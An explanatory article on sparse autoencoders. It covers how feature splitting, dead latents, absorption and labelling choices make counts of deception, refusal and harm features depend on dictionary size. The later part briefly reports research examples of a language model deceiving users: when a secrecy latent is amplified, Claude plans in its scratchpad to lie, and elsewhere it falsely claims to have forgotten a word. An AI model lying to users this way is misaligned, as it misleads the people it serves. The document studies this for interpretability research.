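# Feature splitting and dictionary size when counting safety features across language models

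## How sparse autoencoders produce a count of safety features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a language model into a large set of simpler units. Many units respond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, a bug in code, or a refusal. AI safety researchers look for units that respond to harm, deception or refusal, and some count them and compare the totals between models. These totals depend on many training choices and labelling decisions.

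### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activations, which the next layer uses in its computation. The language model under study is the subject model. A concept is any property of the text or of the model's state that a person can name. Most concepts don't have their own number in the list, which makes them harder to find. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron (a single position in the list) in a one-layer model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

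The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and represents more concepts than the space has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes interference, which stays small because most concepts are absent from most tokens.

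A single number can represent two concepts that almost never occur together, with positive values indicating the first and negative values the second. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two concepts in one dimension, a readout that cuts off at zero recovers nearly all the variation in both as the concepts become rarer, while every purely linear readout misses at least half of it.

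### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of values, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few that are not. Each entry in the longer list is a latent. Many papers call these entries "features", but Shi and colleagues keep the word latent, because whether a unit matches a feature of the subject model is exactly what the method has yet to establish. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, the value of latent $i$ is

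$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The latent is active on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then adds up one learned direction $d_i$ for each active latent, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

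$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise training could halve every latent's value and double every $d_i$, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

An invented example with two-number activations shows how the sparsity penalty can favor using one latent over two, even when the reconstruction is worse. Let $x = (3, 4.2)$, $c = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and let the dictionary hold three directions of length one: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Using the first two directions at values 3 and 4.2 reconstructs $x$ perfectly, for a loss of $0.1 \times 7.2 = 0.72$. Using only the third at value 5 gives $(3, 4)$, with a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.5, for a lower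 loss of 0.54.

This loss has no term for meaning or safety. Templeton and colleagues call it a proxy for interpretability and write that it is unclear how to weigh reconstruction error against sparsity, or how to tell whether the balance is right.

Later designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 language models. A JumpReLU latent outputs zero below its own learned threshold, and training penalizes the number of active latents instead of their size. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst picks the number of active latents directly, without a penalty. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens, which fixes the average number of active latents per token and lets a complicated token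 use more than a simple one.

### The quantities that describe a dictionary

The SAE's dictionary is the set of latents and their directions. Five quantities describe it, and the figures in the last column are invented.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Width, or dictionary size | Number of latents in the SAE | 16,000 latents for activations of 2,000 numbers: width 16,000 |
| L0 | Average number of latents active on one token | Three tokens with 40, 60 and 80 active latents: L0 of 60 |
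| Alive latents | Latents active at least once on a large sample of text; the others are dead | 12,000 of 16,000 fire somewhere in the sample: 25% dead |
| Reconstruction loss | Error between original and rebuilt activations, as the unexplained fraction of variance | Variance 50, mean squared error 10: 20% unexplained |
| Loss recovered | Share of the subject model's predictive performance that survives when the SAE's output replaces the activations | Prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 5.0 with zeros in place of the activations, 2.3 with the SAE's output: (5.0 − 2.3) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 90% |

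The analyst chooses a dictionary's width, which is the number of latents it contains. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to the same one-layer model. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that published widths describe fitted dictionaries and do not count a model's features. They cite a similar remark from the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

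Some of a dictionary's latents are also dead, meaning that they never fire on the sampled text. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance, but the share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from roughly 2% to 35% to 65%. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million alive latents, so a 32-fold increase in width produced less than a twelvefold increase in alive latents. The sample was ten million tokens, so a latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens would most likely count as dead.

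Reconstruction loss is a poor guide to width because it also depends on L0, the number of active latents, which $K$ sets in a TopK SAE. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. With $K$ fixed at 20, increasing the width eightfold, from 16,384 to 131,072 latents, lowered the loss from 0.169 to 0.155. With the width fixed at 65,536, quadrupling $K$ from 10 to 40 lowered the loss by more, from 0.182 to 0.138.

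The two measures of fidelity can also diverge. He and colleagues report the rise in prediction loss itself (0.3 in the table's example) rather than the share recovered. On Qwen3-1.7B, a higher L0 made little difference to the variance explained but generally brought the subject model's predictions closer to normal. Two dictionaries that explain the same share of variance may therefore preserve different amounts of the information the model uses.

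### From a dictionary to "60 deception features"

A safety feature is a latent that, by some stated rule, responds to or promotes harm, deception, refusal or a similar concept. A count of such features, such as 60 deception features in one model, depends on a series of choices by the analyst, starting with which layer and training text to use. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Their training text contained none of the human-and-assistant dialogue on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. A study by He and colleagues used educational web pages. Both groups still found latents related to refusal, but a different layer or body of text would have given them a different dictionary to count in.

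The next step is to find out what each latent responds to, by running text through the subject model and the SAE and keeping the passages on which the latent is most active. Li and colleagues kept the ten strongest spans for each latent, none longer than 32 tokens; Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 inputs. The analyst decides which text to run, how many passages to keep and whether to look only at the strongest. Looking only at the strongest can make a latent seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script and found that 98% of the tokens were Arabic where it was most active, compared with 25% where it was barely active.

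A dictionary has too many latents for people to label, so a language model usually does it. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarize the spans, or answer "Cannot Tell" if it found no pattern, and then check each summary against the spans in a separate conversation. Labels made this way are sometimes wrong, and a different labelling model or prompt would produce different ones.

Then comes the rule, where practice varies a great deal:

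- In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of lying by language models, the rule was a search of the labels of a Gemma Scope SAE for keywords such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood".
- In *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models (models that score other models' answers), the rule was a rating from 1, for no safety relevance, to 5, for unsafe content or refusal.
- Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and discarded only what fell below "Maybe".
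- He and colleagues went by activity instead of labels. They took a harmful request with a refusal as its answer, and looked for latents that fired often and strongly on the tokens of the refusal.

Counting the features on the list these rules produce also requires judgment. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses features from transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the output of part of a layer from its input. Its list of deception-related features includes at least six separate entries named "secret", three of them in layer 4. These could count as six features or as one concept that appears six times. Two of the most frequent entries are named "negation" and "data privacy", which a stricter rule would probably exclude.

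In a hypothetical example, an SAE has 16,000 latents, of which 12,000 are alive and 9,000 get a usable label. Of those, 150 rate at least "Maybe" for deception and 60 rate "Yes". If 25 of the 60 have near-identical labels about secrecy, merging them into one leaves 36. All three totals (150, 60 and 36) describe the same subject model and the same SAE. An accurate summary is that 60 latents, in a dictionary of this width at this layer, met this rule on this text.

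### Why anyone compares the counts

The main attraction of counting safety features is that it offers a way to compare a smaller model with a larger one. If the larger model has many more latents for concealment or manipulation than a smaller one from the same family, that might indicate that safety-related representations grow with capability, perhaps before any behavioural test detects a difference. An SAE also learns its latents without a list of concepts to look for, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to test for. Templeton and colleagues count this among the method's main advantages.

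Li and colleagues compared model families rather than sizes, counting toxicity-related features in Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mistral had the most in every category of relevance, and Qwen2 had the fewest explicitly toxic ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to weaker safety training in Mistral and stronger safety training in Qwen2. On that reading, a high count indicates a less safe model, whereas the argument from capability would take the same count as a sign of a richer set of concepts.

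Because each model needs its own dictionary, it is also hard to attribute the gap to safety training. Li and colleagues varied the SAE's width and found that their method's results on toxicity detection changed by about three points. That is reassuring about the method, whose purpose is to generate training data, but it doesn't show how much the number of toxicity features changed, which matters because concepts tend to split into finer latents as a dictionary grows.

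Even an accurate count of safety features would need careful interpretation. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and biological weapons, but they caution against reading much into the mere existence of such latents. They published this warning with their first results in May 2024 and kept it in the May 2026 version. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying to someone are different things. A broad sample of human writing includes many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it would be odd if a model trained on it had no representation of them. A latent for dangerous AI may even be active while a model explains that it is harmless. Templeton and colleagues think it is more useful to ask when these latents activate.

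Their steering experiments suggest the same thing. When they set a latent for secrecy to five times its maximum value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user, so the latent can influence behaviour, at least when artificially amplified. In another test, Claude was asked to forget a word and falsely claimed that it had. Raising a latent for "internal conflicts and dilemmas", which a keyword search for deception would have missed, made Claude admit that it could not forget.

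Templeton and colleagues also warn that "messy feature splitting" might group fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty into latents in different ways, which could change some results. They had seen no evidence of this in their own work. The grouping matters more for counting such latents than for their claim that the latents exist.

A count of safety features depends on both the subject model and the dictionary fitted to it. When two models have different counts, the difference could come from the models or from their dictionaries, and the counts alone are not enough to determine which.

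## What changes when the dictionary grows and the model stays the same

The simplest way to see how much of a count comes from the dictionary is to train SAEs of several widths on the same model. The model's concepts stay the same, so any change in the number of latents for a concept comes from the SAEs. Bricken and colleagues did this with their one-layer model, training six SAEs of increasing width with the same sparsity penalty.

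### How one latent becomes several

Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent SAE had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent SAE had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. Together the three seemed to cover the same tokens as the original latent. The 16,384-latent SAE had many more base64 latents. When several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one, it is called feature splitting.

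The subject model uses the split between letters and digits in its predictions, even though the split looks arbitrary. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would join two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token can't have another digit after it. The digit latent therefore does much less than the letter latent to make digits likely as the next token. Even so, the number of base64 features in this model is 1, 3 or many, depending on which SAE the analyst uses.

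Latents can merge as well as split as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found both when they linked three latents for words in technical writing, from the 512-latent SAE, to latents with similar activity in the larger SAEs. A fine latent can therefore have more than one broad parent, so an analyst can't recover the number of broad concepts by tracing each latent back to a single ancestor. Splitting can also be extensive enough that the second-largest SAE had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. One latent in the 16,384-latent SAE fires on "the" in machine-learning text and makes words like "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to come next.

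Templeton and colleagues saw splitting in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE with about 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million SAE had two, and the 34-million SAE had eleven. The three SAEs had roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so the number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as the number of live latents. This is a single example, and the base64 latents grew more slowly, only tripling when the dictionary first grew eightfold.

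Splitting varies with L0 as well as width. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tests for splitting with a simple classifier that predicts, from the values of only $k$ latents, whether a word begins with a given letter. If the classifier does much better with two latents than with one, the SAE has probably split the concept in two. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the test found a split for "L" but not for "N". Across all the SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, splits were more common when L0 was lower, so two dictionaries of the same width can split the same concept a different number of times.

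### Alive latents are a better measure of size than width

The large share of dead latents in the biggest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, which has 34 million latents, isn't an inevitable result of its width. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a method that leaves very few latents dead, and reports a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. If nearly all of those latents are alive, the GPT-4 SAE has more working latents than the Claude 3 Sonnet one at about half the width.

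The number of alive latents can keep increasing as the dictionary grows, even when the SAE is trained on only one concept. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, trained SAEs of six widths on 50,000 gradients for the concept "Monster", always with 32 latents active at a time. It counted a latent as alive if it was active on at least one input.

| Width | Alive latents | Share alive |
|---|---|---|
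| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

*ELROND* concludes that most of the extra capacity goes unused, and recommends the smallest dictionary as the most efficient. That is sensible for choosing an SAE, but the table is less reassuring for counting features, because each doubling of the width added between 41% and 49% more alive latents, and the number was still growing at the largest size.

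Some alive latents are also close to useless. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fire extremely rarely, around one token in ten million in one of their SAEs. Almost none of these had a clear meaning, and the researchers think they come from SAE training and don't reflect anything in the subject model. In a replication published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and most of these had almost the same encoder weights. An SAE can therefore have few or no dead latents and still contain many useless ones.

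Not every rare latent is junk, however. As the dictionary grew, Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer latents outside this cluster, which suggested to them that even a one-layer model had more features to find. *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows a similar shift in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. As the width rose from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, most firing frequencies fell, although a small group of very frequent latents remained. Rarer latents make a large dictionary harder to label because they provide fewer examples. In that test's sample of about 20 million tokens, a latent that fires once in ten million tokens would fire only about twice.

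### Testing whether a new latent adds information

Knowing that a larger SAE has more latents doesn't tell us how many describe something that the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a test for this called SAE stitching. The test takes latent $j$ from the larger SAE and adds its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction:

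$$\hat{x}_{\text{stitched}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_j(x)\,d_j$$

If the error falls on average, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched version now includes it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent.

For example, suppose an activation is $(3, 2)$ and the small SAE reconstructs it as $(3, 0)$, for a squared error of 4. Adding a latent with value 2 and direction $(0, 1)$ gives $(3, 2)$ and reduces the error to zero, so the latent is novel. Adding one with value 3 and direction $(1, 0)$ instead gives $(6, 0)$ and raises the error to 13. That latent is useful only as a replacement for the one the small SAE already has.

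Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compare the direction of each latent in the larger SAE with every direction in the smaller one. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its best match is below a threshold. They add all the novel latents to the smaller SAE, then swap in the rest by replacing groups of its latents with groups of similar latents from the larger SAE. This turns the smaller SAE into the larger one. Adding novel latents raises L0, and swapping usually lowers it, because the larger SAE can express the same information with fewer active latents.

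They ran this on eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. To check that the results weren't specific to GPT-2, they repeated the test on two Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

When the GPT-2 dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) of the larger SAE's latents counted as novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

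Later work often gives a lower figure. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites the stitching study for the claim that only one-third of latents are novel when the dictionary doubles. The two papers share a first author, but the text of the stitching study doesn't state this fraction. It gives the 657 latents for the smallest pair and shows the proportions for other pairs only in a chart. One-third is best taken as a rough figure for GPT-2 Small, not a constant for all SAEs.

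The share also depends on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 by looking at where added latents stopped reducing the error. The shortcut can misclassify latents. Suppose a latent in the larger SAE is an equal mix of three perpendicular directions that the smaller SAE already has. Its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so at a threshold of 0.7 it would count as novel even though it only combines existing directions. Such mixtures are plausible, since Leask and colleagues found latents in larger SAEs that closely resemble several latents in a smaller one.

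When Leask and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs of the same size, they found that 94% of the latents were reconstruction latents, so about 6% had no close match even though the dictionary hadn't grown. The 43% in the smallest pair is far above this baseline, which is good evidence that larger dictionaries pick up new information. However, the evidence comes from two fairly small language models and from SAEs much smaller than the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet.

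*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar mixture in SAEs for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize whole documents. Some latents in a larger SAE also appear in the smaller one, some cover only part of what their nearest match covers, and some have little in common with any latent in the smaller SAE. The paper calls both of the last two groups "novel", a broader use of the word than Leask and colleagues'.

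### Which concepts have a latent of their own

In Claude 3 Sonnet, a group of latents about earthquakes appears only in the larger dictionaries. The group is near the San Francisco latents in the 4-million and 34-million SAEs. The 1-million SAE has no counterpart in that neighbourhood, and none of its nearest latents seem related to earthquakes.

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the dictionaries were by choosing concepts in advance and looking for a latent for each. They ran a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation. For example, a latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one for such physicists,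 "especially" Feynman, would barely pass.

Even the 34-million SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name tens of streets in many parts of the city. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name with a space on either side, which overcounts words with other meanings, such as "lead". In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When they adjusted for the number of alive latents, the curves relating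 this chance to frequency were nearly the same for all three SAEs.

With 1 million alive latents, the 50% point is therefore near one occurrence in a million tokens, or $10^{-6}$. With 12 million, it is near $8 \times 10^{-8}$. The table applies this rule to four concepts of different rarity. The likelihoods are approximate because the rule gives only the curve's 50% point.

| Frequency of the concept | 1 million alive latents | 12 million alive latents |
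|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ (once in 100,000 tokens) | 10 times the threshold: likely | 120 times: very likely |
| $10^{-6}$ (once in a million) | At the threshold: about even | 12 times: likely |
| $10^{-7}$ (once in ten million) | One tenth: unlikely | 1.2 times: about even |
| $10^{-8}$ (once in a hundred million) | One hundredth: very unlikely | About one eighth: unlikely |

The two dictionaries differ most for concepts with frequencies between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ per token. The number of alive latents a dictionary needs to represent a concept is roughly inversely proportional to the concept's frequency, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion alive latents. Templeton and colleagues expect that the training text would have to grow in proportion.

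The frequency that matters may be the one in the SAE's training text or in the subject model's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two, because their SAEs trained on a mixture very similar to the model's pretraining text. If the SAE's text matters, an SAE trained on educational web pages is likely to have fewer latents for blackmail or phishing than one of the same size trained on a broad sample of the internet. Some support for this comes from *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), in which an SAE for bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts. The study attributes this to how few of the photographs showed them.

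A concept can be present in the reconstruction without having its own latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York State would together specify New York City. A larger SAE might then have a New York City latent that passes the completeness test without adding any information. The completeness test finds concepts with a dedicated latent, while stitching finds latents that improve the reconstruction, so a latent can pass one test and fail the other.

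### Why a safety count rises

Safety concepts should follow the same pattern, since SAE training treats them no differently from cities or chemical elements. For example, a model might represent 40 concepts related to deception, ten at each of the four frequencies in the table. If we count "likely" as yes, "unlikely" as no and "about even" as half, an SAE with 1 million alive latents would have one latent for each of 15 concepts, and an SAE with 12 million would cover 25. If each of the 15 concepts in the smaller SAE split into two latents in the larger one, the larger SAE would have $15 \times 2 + 10 = 40$ deception latents, compared with 15 in the smaller one.

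Of the 25 additional latents, 15 come from splitting and 10 represent concepts that the model already had but that had no latent in the smaller SAE. Merging the split latents would remove the first group and still leave 25 concepts in the larger SAE, compared with 15 in the smaller one. Dismissing the whole increase as an artefact would discard 10 real concepts. If the two SAEs belonged to different models, the same counts could make the second model appear to have many more deception concepts even if both models had the same ones.

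Dividing the count by the size of the dictionary doesn't solve this. In the example, it would give 15 deception latents per million in the smaller SAE and about 3 per million in the larger one, which reverses the apparent difference. Dividing would work only if the number of latents of every kind grew in proportion to the dictionary, and it doesn't. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tracks latents that respond to a single token in SAEs for GPT-2 Small. As the width rose eightfold, from 4 to 32 times the size of the model's activations, these latents went from 0.8% to 1.48% of the total. Their number therefore grew about fifteenfold, nearly twice as fast as the dictionary.

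A larger dictionary also gives a labelling rule more chances to be wrong. As a control, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* matched labelled concepts to latents in an untrained SAE. The matching scores rose steadily as the width went from 128 to 4,096, because a larger pool contains more latents that fit a label by chance. In a safety count, a rule that wrongly accepts just one latent in 100,000 would add about 10 false entries for an SAE with 1 million latents and 120 for one with 12 million. Both are large next to the 15 and 40 in the example.

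It is less clear whether the growth ever stops. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller SAEs show this set at a lower resolution. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found some evidence of a limit in very small networks, which had 64 hidden neurons and were trained on a task with a known bound on the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing at every size, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared. Nobody knows the right number of features for a language model, so it is much harder to tell whether a plateau there reflects the true total or just the penalty.

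Leask and colleagues doubt that any width gives a complete list of features that can't be broken down further, but *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that larger SAEs should yield a growing set of "persistent features" that appear in every SAE larger still. It also predicts that a broad latent that splits at one size should return at a larger size if the sparsity is right. If that holds for safety concepts, analysts could count the latents that persist across several widths rather than every latent in one dictionary.

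## Why training splits concepts into finer features

Much of the splitting occurs because giving a common combination of concepts its own latent is often an easy way to lower the training loss. Splitting also occurs because some concepts imply one another and some can't be represented by a single direction.

### Sparsity rewards combinations

Leask and colleagues illustrate the basic mechanism with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, with one direction for each. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and needs two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and needs only one. The larger dictionary gives a sparser reconstruction even though the model has no additional concepts.

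Representing a blue square with one combined latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using separate latents for "blue" and "square". If the two concepts are perpendicular directions of length one, the separate latents each have a value of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the combined latent still helps because it uses one of the $K$ active latents instead of two.

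The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests. For example, a hypothetical model might represent four harm topics (weapons, drugs, fraud and malware) and three ways of asking (a direct question, a story and a claim to be doing research).

| Properties | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 6, with 2 active | 9, with 1 active |
| 4 harm topics, 3 ways of asking | 7, with 2 active | 12, with 1 active |
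| The same, in 5 languages | 12, with 3 active | 60, with 1 active |

An analyst counting harm features would find four in the seven-latent dictionary, because the other three latents, for ways of asking, also fire on harmless requests. In the 12-latent dictionary, every latent involves a harm topic, so the count triples to 12. If each of those latents also split across five languages, the count could reach 60.

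Combining concepts is more often the better use of a latent in a large dictionary, because a small dictionary still lacks latents for common concepts. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and every concept has length one. A latent for a concept the SAE lacks lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time the concept appears. A latent that combines two concepts the SAE already has lowers it by only about 0.056 each time the pair appears. The combination is the better use of a latent only if the pair is at least 16 times as common as the missing concept. As the dictionary grows, the concepts it lacks become rarer, so more combinations meet this threshold.

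Demian Till's post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* argues that SAEs create combined features because these increase sparsity. The discussion below the post describes a further risk, that an SAE may use latents for combinations and leave out less common concepts altogether. A large dictionary could then have many latents for requests about weapons and none for a rare form of deception.

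### Breaking latents into simpler parts

If large SAEs combine concepts, it should be possible to separate them again. Leask and colleagues tried this with meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the latent directions of another SAE instead of a language model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 latent directions in an SAE for GPT-2 Small.

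The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These combinations make sense because they reduce the penalty. Four perpendicular parts of length one would add $4\lambda$ to the penalty as separate latents, but only $2\lambda$ as one combined latent.

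To check that the parts were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

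This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE aren't atomic, meaning they can be broken down into simpler parts. However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. The parts may not be atomic either, since they come from an SAE with its own width and sparsity. A meta-SAE can therefore show that a count of 12 includes combinations without establishing that the true number is seven.

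### Absorption leaves holes in general latents

Colours and shapes can vary independently, but some concepts imply others. For example, the word "short" starts with S. An SAE can use one fewer active latent on this word if its "short" latent also encodes the fact that the word starts with S, while the general "starts with S" latent stays off. *A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption. The general latent then fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short".

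The study used first letters because the correct answer is known for every word. The researchers gave the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activations on that word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the activations, to predict its first letter. They then looked for the SAE latent closest to each letter's probe. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes' performance.

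One latent, in layer 3, seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. It didn't fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word did. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the general latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information.

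The researchers then set each latent to zero to see which ones affected the answer. Zeroing the "short" latent cut the model's score for S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6 points, while zeroing any other latent changed it by no more than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information in that latent, at least for this word.

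#### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a general concept appears on 25% of tokens and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. With a separate latent for each, both are active on 5% of tokens and only the general latent is active on another 20%. If each active latent has a value of 1, the average penalty is $(0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 1)\lambda = 0.30\lambda$. If the specific latent absorbs the general concept, only one latent is active at a time and the average penalty falls to $0.25\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

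This calculation ignores the greater length of the specific latent's new direction. If the penalty includes that length, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, the average is about 0.27, still below 0.30. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof behind this argument compares only one family of solutions, so it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs concepts. Still, the study found absorption in a small SAE trained on artificial data with these frequencies, and also in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty.

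Absorption can also be partial. In another artificial test, the specific concept appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The general latent still fired when both were present, but at a value of 0.67 instead of 1. A rule that counts only strong activity could miss such cases.

#### How common absorption is

*A is for Absorption* measures absorption in three steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter, including any that result from ordinary splitting.
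2. Find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. Count a word as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer (at least 1.0 more than the next) and its direction has a similarity of more than 0.025 to the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. For example, if the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents miss 150, and 100 of those pass the last step, the rate is 10%. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of the model, where the first-letter information has already moved to another token.

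The study found absorption in every SAE it tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues describe a later benchmark of more than 200 SAEs. In that benchmark, increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports a related measure, the rate of full absorption of first letters. In full absorption, all the main latents are below the activity threshold while another latent supplies a substantial part of the information. The rate was 21.4% in BatchTopK SAEs with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small, and 17.0% in an SAE for Mistral-7B.

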